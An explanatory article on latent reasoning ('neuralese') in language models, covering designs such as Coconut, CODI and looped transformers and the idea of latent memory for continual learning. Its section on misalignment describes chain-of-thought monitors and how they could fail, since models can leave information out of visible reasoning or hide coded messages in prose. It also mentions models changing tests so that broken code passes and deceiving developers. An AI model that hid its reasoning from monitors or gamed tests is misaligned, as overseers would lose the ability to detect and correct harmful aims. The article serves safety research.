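# Neuralese and latent reasoning: the prospect of better continual learning and the risk of undetected misalignment

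## How language models reason and remember today

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model carries forward as vectors (ordered lists of numbers) instead of text. "Neuralese" is an informal name for thoughts, memories or messages in that form. The language models in wide use in late 2026 do most of their long reasoning in ordinary written language, and most of what they keep between sessions is also written language. Some researchers expect that switching to vectors would help models learn during use, while others fear that it would hide harmful reasoning from the people who oversee the models.

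### One forward pass

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary has around 100,000 of them. Nearly all large models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The network converts each token of its input into a vector of several thousand numbers and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its result to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

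After the top layer, the network turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. One run through the layers, from bottom to top, is called a forward pass and yields one new token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

A language model can work through several stages of a calculation in a single pass. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) followed a sum through the layers of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Yan used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read one fact from the vectors at one layer. The structure of the sum became readable first, while the correct answer still ranked far down the list of candidate tokens. Features of the calculation became readable next, followed by the individual digits of the result. The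 correct token reliably ranked first only near the output.

But the number of steps in a pass is limited. Qwen3-235B, a very deep open model from 2025, has 94 layers. The essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* counts five operations per layer that must run one after another, or 470 in a pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes a finer count that includes individual additions and multiplications. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, it puts the longest chain of such steps in one pass at no more than 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithm appears because a computer can add a long list of numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, so doubling the list adds only one round. At the model's maximum text length,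 the formula gives 11,662. Doubling the text raises this limit by only 20 steps, so a longer prompt mostly adds work that the network can do in parallel.

### Chain of thought

To solve the problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" without writing out intermediate steps, a model must compute B in one layer and add 1 to it in a later one. A longer chain of equations needs more layers in sequence, and a long enough chain needs more than the model has.

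A chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer, removes that limit. The model first writes "B = 5", which becomes part of its input, so the next pass starts at the bottom layer with the problem already reduced to 1 + 5. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain to the notes a person jots down during a hard calculation. Writing a thousand tokens gives the model a thousand passes in a row, and each pass can build on the text from earlier ones.

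Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used this problem to find out when the answer forms. They trained a separate probe for every layer and token position on 10,000 problems that differed only in their numbers and letters, then tested the probes on 2,000 more. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the best probe at any point before the chain of thought identified A correctly in about 18% of cases, not far above the 10% expected from guessing a digit. During the chain, the figure was 97% or more. Probes could identify B about half the time before the chain and always during it. The researchers then swapped vectors between runs on two different problems. Swaps within the chain of thought could change the final answer, but swaps in the part where the model first read the problem did not.

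The experiment tested models of 3 to 34 billion parameters on toy problems, and the prompt included worked examples, so the models didn't need to solve the problems in one pass. The results show where the models did the computation, but don't rule out that they could have done it in one pass.

Tests that forbid written reasoning come closer to measuring how much a model can do in one pass. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that, without a chain of thought, frontier models could do only a few additions in a row, and even the biggest could not multiply two small matrices (grids of numbers). They did substantially better when allowed to reason in text. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models with little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition, but none scored above 60% at multiplication or division. The reasoning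 models did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. Both sets of scores are over a year old, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* warns that models could learn to do more in one pass. Training can improve what a model does in a pass, though it does not add layers.

The written chain is important because a standard transformer has no other way to send a result from its later layers back to its earlier ones, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out. According to *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from April 2025, a choice among 100,000 tokens carries log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the several thousand numbers in the residual stream. Everything else at the top of the stack is lost when the software picks a token, and this loss is called the text bottleneck. The bit count compares capacities and doesn't measure how much useful thought is lost,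 since much of what the residual stream holds may be of no use to the next step.

### The context window as a temporary memory

Each pass leaves vectors for later passes to use, as well as a token. At each layer, attention computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. A later token produces a query vector, the network compares it with all the earlier keys, and the values whose keys match best feed into the later token's residual stream. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. When a model answers a question about the third page of a contract, it uses the vectors stored for that page instead of processing the page again.

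Today's models already carry a great deal of latent state (the vectors inside the network, as opposed to its text output) from token to token, but they can't send it back to lower layers. A vector that layer 60 produces at one token is available to layer 61 at the next token, but never to layer 1. Although the cache lets a model use an enormous amount of earlier computation, every path through it leads up the same stack of layers and ends at the top. Designs for latent reasoning add a route from higher layers back to lower ones, or run some of the layers more than once.

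The cache covers only the context window, the text that a model can take in at one time. By early 2026 several models had windows of one to two million tokens, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer. A window that size can hold a shelf of novels, but an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) can still fill it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary and continues from it with a new cache. Details that the summary omits are no longer in the context window. Each new conversation starts with an empty window.

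A model can learn within its context window. In the arithmetic experiment by Kudo and colleagues, the prompt began with three solved problems, and the models picked up the format and solved new problems almost without error. Their weights, the billions of numerical settings that training fixes and every conversation shares, did not change. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020.

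Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier abilities. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* observes that a language model can often learn a new task well in context, but that no general method exists for retaining what it learned beyond that context. Developers freeze a model's weights before release, so praise or correction in a chat does not change them.

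### Three places to keep a lesson

In most current memory features, the software stores notes or past conversations and puts them back into the context window when they seem relevant. For example, an agent at a software company might find, after an hour of failed attempts, that a test passes only if someone restarts the database first. It could write that in a file for a later session to read. An employee can open, correct or delete the file.

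The company could instead save latent state, such as the key-value cache from the session or a compressed version of it. A later session would load the vectors directly instead of reading a sentence about databases. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that researchers have already compressed caches and combined them across several bodies of text, though often only to make models cheaper to run. Such a memory might keep details that a short note would drop, such as which half-explored explanations looked promising, but a person who opened it would find only numbers.

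The company could also train the model on records of the session, which would store the lesson in the model's weights. Later sessions could then use the lesson without looking it up, but it would be stored among billions of other weights, with no single entry to inspect or erase. Some designs fall between these options, such as Google's Titans, which has a small memory module that updates its own weights during use while the main model stays frozen.

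Adjusting a network's weights for a new task can ruin its performance on old ones, because the same weights serve many skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. The standard defence is to mix old training material in with the new. Another is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones.

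Sources disagree about how serious a problem forgetting still is. Transformer reports that forgetting is as inevitable in large language models as it was in small networks, and possibly worse at larger sizes. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues nearly the opposite. Developers train a model in successive stages, first on general text, then on examples of good answers, then by trial and error with rewards, and this would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. The essay also argues that larger models already trained on a broad range of text forget less, and that apparent forgetting often leaves the knowledge intact in the inner layers, where a little retraining can recover it.

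The argument from training stages is strong when a developer plans the training. It is weaker when a model updates itself every night on whatever one customer's work contained, because nobody has balanced that material against what the model already knew. Even according to the essay, scale has reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

### Misalignment and the chain-of-thought monitor

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. In a mild case, a coding model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. More serious misalignment might lead a model to deceive its developers or work around their security controls.

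A chain-of-thought monitor looks for signs of such aims in what the model writes before it acts, and raises an alarm if the reasoning points to harmful intent. The monitor may be a person, but more often it is another AI model, which can be a weaker one that the developer has more reason to trust. According to Hashim, OpenAI said in 2025 that this kind of monitoring had helped it catch misaligned behaviour while training a new model. Many safety researchers therefore think readable reasoning is worth protecting.

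People can follow these chains as a by-product of training. A model first learns to predict human writing, so it tends to use words in the senses that people give them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that later training rewards a chain of thought for helping to solve problems, which could weaken the link with ordinary language if developers scaled it up far enough. *What is neuralese?*, an explainer from September 2026, points out that models can already leave important information out of their visible reasoning, and that they might hide a coded message in harmless-looking prose. A model may also complete a short thought within one forward pass without writing it down, though long reasoning is harder to keep out of the text.

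*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computation that a system can perform without passing through readable text. For a model that reasons in words, this equals the depth of a single pass, no matter how much the model writes. Keeping text notes or summaries between sessions doesn't change it.

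### The word "neuralese"

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) coined the word "neuralese" for messages between cooperating agents, rather than for private reasoning. In one of the paper's games, two cars had to cross an intersection without seeing each other, and at every step each car's network sent the other a vector of 64 numbers. The numbers had no preset meaning. Training adjusted the messages along with everything else until the cars stopped colliding. An observer could not tell from the vectors whether the cars were reporting their coordinates or only announcing when they entered and left the crossing.

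The researchers tried to build a dictionary for translating the vectors into human phrases. They recorded close to 400 games in which human players sent each other more than 2,000 messages in words, then matched each vector with the phrase that would give a listener the most similar belief about the sender's situation. This worked well for the names of colours but barely worked for driving. With translated driving messages, a simulated human listener picked the sender's true situation out of two candidates 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Another network that received the original vectors was right 85% of the time.

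UniReps' *Neural Babel* still used "neuralese" in this sense in 2025, but by then the word had a second meaning. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applied it to a language model that feeds its own output vector back in as its next input, so that the message goes from the model to itself. The essay also described a problem with reusing the 2017 approach. A translator that infers the situation behind a vector could give the same translation to a plan to carry out a request faithfully and a plan to sabotage it, because the same request prompted both. *AI 2027* extended the term to memory, describing a fictional company whose models replace their text notes with shared banks of vectors.

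People still use the word "neuralese" loosely. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* uses it only for "reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence", with a threshold of more than 10,000 major operations in sequence without readable text. That is about twenty times as many as Qwen3-235B performs in one pass. A model that ran its layers twice before each token would fall well short of that threshold, but journalists and researchers still used the word in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model reused its layers this way. Stored vectors can meet even the strict definition if a model builds each new memory on the one before. The measure by Sheffield and colleagues counts a chain of opaque memories towards depth just as it counts a chain of opaque thoughts, even when the memories are days apart.

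## How latent reasoning works

Designs for latent reasoning differ in where they feed a network's internal vectors back into its stack of layers and how often they can do so. These two choices largely determine how much reasoning a model can do between one readable word and the next.

### How much a token leaves behind

A token carries at most 16.6 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. A model would have to write nearly 4,000 tokens, or several pages of text, to match one such vector. *AI 2027* roughly estimates that passing vectors back instead of tokens conveys more than 1,000 times as much information.

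*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that the loss happens in two stages. The network first reduces the vector to a probability for each token, and then the software keeps only one token. Suppose a model working through a maze gives 60% to "left" and 40% to "right", and the software picks "left". The next pass starts at the bottom layer with the word "left", which holds no record of how close the two probabilities were.

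These capacities are upper limits. A token carries 16.6 bits only if every token in the vocabulary was equally likely, and a token that the model was 99% sure of carries about 0.015 bits. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *The Latent Space*, that most tokens in a written chain serve grammar and coherence more than the reasoning itself. Vectors may not use their full capacity either. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found that in small models that reason in vectors, a vector's effect on the answer often came from only a few directions, meaning a few fixed combinations of its numbers. A vector with thousands of times the capacity of a token could therefore carry only a little more information that affects the answer.

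### Why the cache does not remove the bottleneck

The Alignment Forum post *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* describes everything a pass computes, apart from the token, as "deleted" from the next pass's point of view. It adds that the key-value cache stores a lot of information but doesn't change this conclusion. The description is misleading about memory, because the cache makes an enormous number of vectors available to later tokens, but it is much more accurate about depth.

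*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls the cached computation "depth-frozen" because it can only move up through the layers. The top layer's output never enters the cache, so when the model processes a later token, it can't run an earlier token's finished result through the lower layers unless it has written that result as text.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example of an error this can cause. A user told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred had taken the day off work, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. The model recommended footwear for a riverbank. When the user asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it said this was highly likely. In related experiments on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, the vector for "bank" was ambiguous in the lower layers and clearly represented a riverbank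 only deep in the network. The lower layers could not use that interpretation when they processed the next question. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but they have the same restriction on where information can flow.

The general problem is keeping a running state up to date. If s is the state and x the latest input, each update has the form

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Each new state depends on the one before, so the network must compute it at a higher layer, and eventually no layers are left. Some problems need fewer layers because much of the work can be done in parallel. To find whether a string of 1,024 binary digits contains an odd number of ones, for example, a network can combine the digits in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten layers. For problems that can't be split up this way, the text bottleneck mainly limits serial depth, because a model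 can take only so many dependent steps before it must compress a result into words and start again from the first layer.

### Coconut and CODI

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", sends the top-layer vector straight back to the bottom. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built it at Meta. In an ordinary model, the input at position t is e(xₜ), the vector that the network looks up for token xₜ. Coconut also has a latent mode, in which the input is the previous position's top-layer vector, hₜ₋₁:

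- Writing: inputₜ = e(xₜ)
- Latent mode: inputₜ = hₜ₋₁

This vector, which is fed back into the model, is called a continuous thought. A special marker after the question switches latent mode on, and another switches it off. Each thought also adds keys and values to the cache, so later thoughts can attend to earlier ones. Over n thoughts, the model passes the result through all its layers n times without producing a word.

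An ordinary model has never received its own top-layer vectors as input, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues began with problems that came with written solutions, then removed the written steps in stages. With one thought for each step, a three-step solution goes through these forms:

- Question, step 1, step 2, step 3, answer
- Question, thought, step 2, step 3, answer
- Question, thought, thought, step 3, answer
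- Question, thought, thought, thought, answer

More generally, stage k replaces the first k steps with k × c thoughts. The researchers set c to 1 for logic puzzles and 2 for school mathematics. At each stage, training scores the model only on the text that remains after the thoughts. A thought therefore has to help the model predict that text, but it doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced, so it may represent the step in a way that has no close equivalent in words.

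Training can adjust the thoughts directly because the calculation from one vector to the next is smooth, unlike picking a word. However, the model must compute its thoughts one after another, so n thoughts take n + 1 passes. Models that skipped the stages and went straight to the final form did no better than models trained to answer without reasoning.

In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suspected that the training stages were also a weakness, since a model that learned one stage badly would carry its errors into the next. Their method trains a single model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model learns to write out the steps and the answer. In the student task, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. A small extra network adjusts each thought before it returns to the bottom layer.

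The two tasks meet at the token just before the answer, such as the colon in "The answer is:". By that point, the teacher's vectors reflect all the written steps. Training pushes the student's vectors at that token towards the teacher's, at every layer, by minimising

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_match.

The first two terms measure errors in the text that each task produces. The third is the average absolute difference between the two sets of vectors, and α, β and γ are the weights on the three terms. Shen and colleagues left the last written step out of the teacher's solutions, because the teacher could otherwise copy the result from that step, and its vectors would then contain little information about the reasoning.

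CODI supervises the end point of the reasoning and lets the model choose the steps that lead there, whereas Coconut initially keeps most of the written steps. The first experiments with both methods used very small models, including GPT-2 from 2019. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) later reproduced both methods on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is still tiny compared with the leading laboratories' models.

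### One search in words and in vectors

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on logic puzzles built from made-up words. In one, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. Rules connect these kinds to others. For example, every grimpus is a rorpus. The model must find a chain of rules that leads from Alex to the right answer.

The version of the model that reasoned in words had to name one of the four kinds in its first step. It followed a path to a dead end, then wrote "Every yumpus is a rempus", a rule that is not in the puzzle, and continued from there.

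Coconut could delay choosing a branch. To see what a thought contained, the researchers switched the model back to words after a set number of thoughts and recorded the probability of each kind it might name next. After one thought, the most likely kind was "lempus", with a probability of only 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87, even though it is on the grimpus branch and not under lempus. The model solved the puzzle with two thoughts, but when it had to start writing after one, it produced a path to an irrelevant kind.

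Hao and colleagues interpret this as a breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time. On this account, the first thought holds a mixture of the four options, and the next pass extends them all at once and strengthens the promising ones. A single word couldn't hold this mixture, though a longer written chain could list the four options and check them one by one.

Aswal and colleagues tested that interpretation and found serious problems with it. They trained a second model through the same stages, but with learned filler tokens in place of the fed-back vectors. The filler model showed the same pattern of probabilities, even though it had no recurrence to produce it. When they removed all of Coconut's thoughts at test time, its accuracy on the graph puzzles was 97.8%, compared with 98.0% with the thoughts in place. Hao and colleagues had already found that their variants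 without continuous thoughts did nearly as well on these puzzles.

On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% when Aswal and colleagues removed the continuous thoughts. Copying the thoughts from a run on one problem into a run on another also pulled the output strongly towards that of the first problem, whereas it had no effect on the graph puzzles. Coconut can therefore use its continuous thoughts to reach an answer, but the graph puzzles, the best-known demonstration, are a poor example of this. They show what a vector could hold, but the model probably found its answers mostly in the ordinary layers, with help from the staged training.

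### Soft tokens and invented vocabularies

A model can keep several options open without feeding back its whole top-layer vector by using a soft token, also called a superposed token. This is an average of the vectors for ordinary tokens, weighted by their probabilities. In the maze example, the next input would be 0.6 × e(left) + 0.4 × e(right). This avoids the information loss from picking a single token, but not the earlier loss from reducing the top-layer vector to probabilities. A person can still list the words in the mixture, although the model may come to use particular mixtures in ways that the words don't suggest.

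A model using an abstract chain of thought still passes its reasoning through a bottleneck of discrete symbols, but the symbols have no established meaning for people, and the model learns to use them in training. *AI 2027* mentions artificial languages of this kind as something developers might adopt if they don't adopt vector feedback. An overseer could record every symbol and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

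### Looped transformers

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws et al., 2018) introduced this design. Its network applied a layer to the vectors for all positions in parallel, then applied the same layer again to the results. It could stop early at positions that needed less work. When answering questions about short stories, it applied the layer an average of 2.3 times per position if the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 times if it depended on three.

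Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from 2025, loops only the middle of its stack. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided the network into an opening section P of two layers, a repeating block R of four and a closing section C of two. For input text x and r loops, the calculation is:

- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random numbers
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
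- p = C(sᵣ)

Here p holds the probabilities for the next token. The block receives the processed input e on every loop, because otherwise the input could influence the result only through the starting state. With 32 loops, the eight layers act as 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2).

The researchers chose the number of loops at random during training, averaging about 32 but occasionally going much higher, so a user can choose how many loops to run. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight loops. Unlike Coconut and CODI, Huginn learns to use its loops from ordinary text and doesn't need worked solutions.

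Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, repeats its entire stack of layers up to four times. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the models to predict the next token after every loop, so that each loop ends in a usable answer. A small exit gate estimates the probability of stopping at each loop, and the model stops once the accumulated probability passes a chosen threshold.

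Without correction, a gate that decides when a model stops looping tends to use every loop. Predictions from later loops are slightly better, so the gate selects those loops more often, which gives them more training and improves them further. Zhu and colleagues countered this with a training term that rewards the gate for spreading its choices across loops. In a second stage, they froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only where another loop had measurably improved the prediction.

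Looping saves parameters but not computation. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop requires another full pass through the shared layers, and that the cache normally grows in proportion to the number of loops.

It is less clear whether the loops amount to reasoning in steps. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that a looped model can in principle simulate a chain of thought, with each loop producing one or more latent steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for these steps by translating Huginn's intermediate vectors into words while it did arithmetic, and found little evidence of them. The steps might exist in a form that this method misses, or the extra loops might just refine one guess, which would be useful but would not be step-by-step reasoning.

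### Full-bandwidth transformers

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues writes a token at every step, as an ordinary model does, but also sends the top-layer vector back to the bottom. It combines the two as follows:

inputₜ = (W_H hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W_G eₜ).

W_H and W_G are grids of numbers that the model learns, eₜ is the vector for the token just written, σ squeezes each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the carried vector gets through. The bottom layer now has access to the result of the entire stack's processing of the previous token. This adds less than 1% to the computation in each pass.

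Feedback makes training harder. An ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, because every input is available in advance. With feedback, the input at each position depends on the top-layer vector from the previous position, so the model would have to process the text one token at a time.

Wang and colleagues approximate this with several parallel passes over the same text. After an ordinary first pass, the software moves every top-layer vector one position to the right, combines it with the token there, and runs the whole text through the network again. A third pass repeats this with the new vectors. In one typical schedule, 75% of training batches had one pass, 22% had two and 3% had three. Without the three-pass batches, the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than it had in training, but with them the model stayed stable for hundreds of tokens.

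Wang and colleagues stress that feedback does not increase the total serial depth of writing an answer. A model with L layers that writes T tokens performs about T × L layers in sequence with or without feedback, because each written token is already fed back into the first layer. Feedback sends more information back along with the token. A result can therefore carry over from one pass to the next without appearing in the text, so readers can rely less on the text to follow the model's reasoning.

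The trained model seems to have depended on hidden chains only a few passes long, although its design would allow chains of hundreds of passes. This fits its training, which never rewarded longer chains. Wang and colleagues tried to rebuild the model's cache from the saved text alone, for four mathematics solutions averaging 420 tokens. Three parallel passes recovered the keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the rebuilt cache gave the same next token 99.88% of the time. Three passes can carry feedback across only two positions, so the rebuilt cache came this close without longer chains.

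Related designs feed the vectors back differently. The Latent Recurrent Transformer feeds the top-layer vector into the residual stream and the keys and values. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) extends this design with extra latent thoughts between words. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) lets each part of a layer use the outputs of that layer and all deeper ones at the previous position.

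### Recurrence across positions and recurrence in depth

In Coconut, CODI and the full-bandwidth transformer, a result passes from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next. This recurrence across positions forms a chain that can grow for as long as the model keeps reasoning. Universal Transformers, Huginn, Ouro and reportedly Astra use recurrence in depth, where the vectors pass through the same layers several times at one position, usually for a fixed number of loops.

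| Design | What goes back | Where it re-enters | Longest chain without passing through text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Only the token | Bottom layer, next position | Number of layers |
| Coconut, CODI | Top-layer vector, in place of a token | Bottom layer, next position | About layers × thoughts |
| Huginn | Output of the repeating block | Start of that block, same position | 4 + 4 × loops |
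| Ouro | Output of the whole stack | Bottom layer, same position | Layers × loops |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Top-layer vector, with the token | Bottom layer, next position | About layers × tokens written |

Mozer and colleagues explain why looping through a model's layers cannot replace recurrence across positions when the model must keep track of something indefinitely. For example, a model might have to track a ball hidden under one of several cups as it reads descriptions of a thousand swaps. Running through the layers four times in effect makes the stack four times as tall. If the model follows the swaps one at a time, its representation of the ball's location still moves up the stack with every swap and eventually reaches the top. A model with recurrence across positions can bring that representation back to the bottom after each swap.

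A model that has the connection won't necessarily learn to use it. Mozer and colleagues argue that indefinite tracking requires step-by-step processing during training, and that any model trained entirely in parallel will have limits. The short chains in the full-bandwidth transformer are consistent with that view.

The boundary between the two kinds can also depend on how the operator runs the model. Geiping and colleagues tried starting Huginn's loops from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers. This added a connection across positions and let the model settle one or two loops sooner. But Huginn tends to follow much the same path from any starting state, so information passed this way might fade as the loops continue.

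To save memory, Huginn can reuse a small number of cache slots, with later loops overwriting the entries of earlier ones. With four slots and 32 loops, the first loop on a new token reads what the 29th loop stored for earlier tokens. This gives late results a more direct route into early computation, without passing through text, even though Huginn's developers designed it to loop only in depth. Geiping and colleagues found no loss of quality on a conversation test with four slots, although they had not trained the model to work that way.

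## The case that latent memory would improve continual learning

A model that carries vectors from one reasoning step to the next could also save them for a later session. Supporters expect this memory to keep more of what the model has worked out than written notes can, which would help the model improve with experience. The best-known statement of the idea is in *AI 2027*, where a fictional company, OpenBrain, gives its models "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027.

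### Two kinds of amnesia

*AI 2027* compares today's models to a person with short-term memory loss, who has to write every thought on paper to know what is going on a few minutes later. That person could make slow progress on mathematics or code, but the work would be much easier if they could remember their thoughts without writing them down. The scenario applies the same idea to long-term memory, replacing text notes with banks of vectors. Some banks last for a single multi-step task, and others serve all the agents that work for one person or company, or that do one type of job, such as programming.

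The scenario's technical argument, that a token carries few bits, supports only the case for recurrence. For memory, the scenario offers little beyond the expectation that vectors would be more compressed than text. The comparison also understates what current models can access, because they already have the key-value cache.

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares agents to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and can follow a complicated conversation but forget it by the next day. They rely on diaries and whiteboards, much as agents rely on notes and summaries. This comparison fits better than the one in *AI 2027*, where the patient can't hold a thought long enough to build on it. Feeding vectors back into a network helps with holding a thought, but keeping a lesson until the next day also requires a place to store it and a way to retrieve it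 when it is useful.

### Four advantages that supporters claim

The case for latent memory combines several independent claims. One is that vectors let a model carry more information between reasoning steps, such as several possible explanations for a crash instead of only the one it writes down. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites the researcher Eric Drexler's point that it would be strange if the best language for machines that can use vectors consisted of tokens for "mouth noises". It also gives the counterargument that the token bottleneck may be useful, because the lower layers can specialise in basic reading if they don't have to handle everything from the top layers. This claim is only about reasoning, and a model could reason better with vectors without retaining anything afterwards.

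Vectors might also lose less information than a text summary when an agent's context is compacted. Whoever writes a summary has to guess what the agent will need later. If the summary mentions only that several fixes to the login test failed, the agent may try the same fixes again. A compressed cache could keep details that a written summary might omit.

Some skills are hard to put into words. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, give the example of a first lecture in machine learning. Years later, a researcher may not remember the lecturer's first word, but still uses the intuition gained from the lecture. Yu and colleagues make a similar argument about agents that work through screens or cameras, where a written description loses the spatial layout, the details of on-screen controls and the continuity of events. The argument is strong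 for images but weaker for an agent that works entirely in text, because the examples from which it learned a skill still exist as text, and the model can reread them.

Finally, developers could train a latent memory end to end. If a later answer is wrong, the training software can trace the error back through the stored vectors to the network that wrote them, and adjust that network directly. It can't do this through a written summary, because tracing the error requires an unbroken chain of smooth calculations, and picking words breaks it.

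Developers can still train summaries by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. In *CompactionRL* (2026), an agent writes a summary whenever its context is nearly full and then continues from it, so training also improves how it writes summaries. *RECAP* (2026) points out that the reward at the end of a long task reflects the whole attempt, while the effect of any one summary depends on many later actions and perhaps on later summaries. Vectors offer a more direct training signal, at least over short spans, because errors can be traced back through them. Tracing errors back through every step of a task that lasts for days would take a great deal of computation, so a latent memory would probably have to learn from rewards too.

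### Compacting 200,000 tokens to 2,000

Suppose a coding agent fills 200,000 tokens with files, test results and its own reasoning, then replaces them with a summary of 2,000 tokens. At no more than 16.6 bits per token, the sizes are:

- Original text: 200,000 × 16.6 bits, or about 415 kilobytes
- Summary: 2,000 × 16.6 bits, or about 4 kilobytes

The model's cache for the original text is far larger. If the model has 60 layers, and each layer stores a key of 1,024 numbers and a value of 1,024 numbers for every token, at two bytes per number, the cache takes

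200,000 × 60 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 49 gigabytes.

The example needs 122,880 numbers per token, which is realistic. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) count 96,256 for Qwen3-235B in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*.

The cache is about 118,000 times as large as the text, but it doesn't hold 118,000 times as much information. The software computes every key and value from the text and the model's fixed weights, so anyone with the text and the same model can compute the cache again. It therefore holds no more information about the task than the text does. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality. If X is whatever the agent needs to know about the task, T is the text and C is the cache, then

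I(X; C) ≤ I(X; T),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The same is true of a model that reasons in continuous thoughts, as long as the design adds no randomness, because those thoughts also follow from the text and the weights.

A latent memory saves recomputation compared with the full text, and the saving can be large. Loading the cache means the model doesn't have to process 200,000 tokens again. If the model spent an hour on continuous thoughts that it had to compute one after another, repeating them would take another hour. But a company that keeps the 415-kilobyte text file has lost no information.

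A latent memory can also save information that the summary loses. The summary has room for at most 1% of what the text could hold, and a compressed cache might keep some of the rest. Even if the software shrinks the cache to 2,000 positions, it still holds about 490 megabytes, more than 1,000 times the size of the full text. The main obstacle is therefore writing the vectors in a form the model can use, rather than capacity.

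### Designs that store vectors

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a small key-value cache for one body of text, such as a company's annual report or a patient's records, while the model's weights stay frozen. The cache starts as the keys and values for the first few hundred or few thousand tokens of the text. The model then receives chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens and holds conversations with itself about them.

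Training adjusts the stored keys and values until the model answers as if the chunk were in front of it. If Z is the stored cache, c a chunk and x the conversation so far, training minimises the sum, over all tokens in all conversations, of

KL( P(next token given c and x) ‖ P(next token given Z and x) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The software reads the memory by loading Z into the cache slots, as if the model had just processed one token of text for each slot.

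Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training the cache only to predict the original text. The model could then reproduce that text perfectly, with a memory 107 times smaller than the full cache. But it did badly on other kinds of question, even though the vectors contained all the information in the text.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, training a cartridge that matches the full text takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips. An agent couldn't wait that long every time its context filled up. The attention-matching method of Zweiger and colleagues avoids this training by solving a series of small equations. The software has the model repeat the context and records the queries the model produces. It keeps the keys that attract the most attention from those queries and drops the others.

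With fewer keys, the compacted text would attract too little attention compared with whatever comes after it. The method therefore gives each remaining key a correction, β, chosen so that for a typical query q

Σ exp(q · kⱼ) over all the original keys ≈ Σ exp(q · kⱼ + βⱼ) over the keys that remain.

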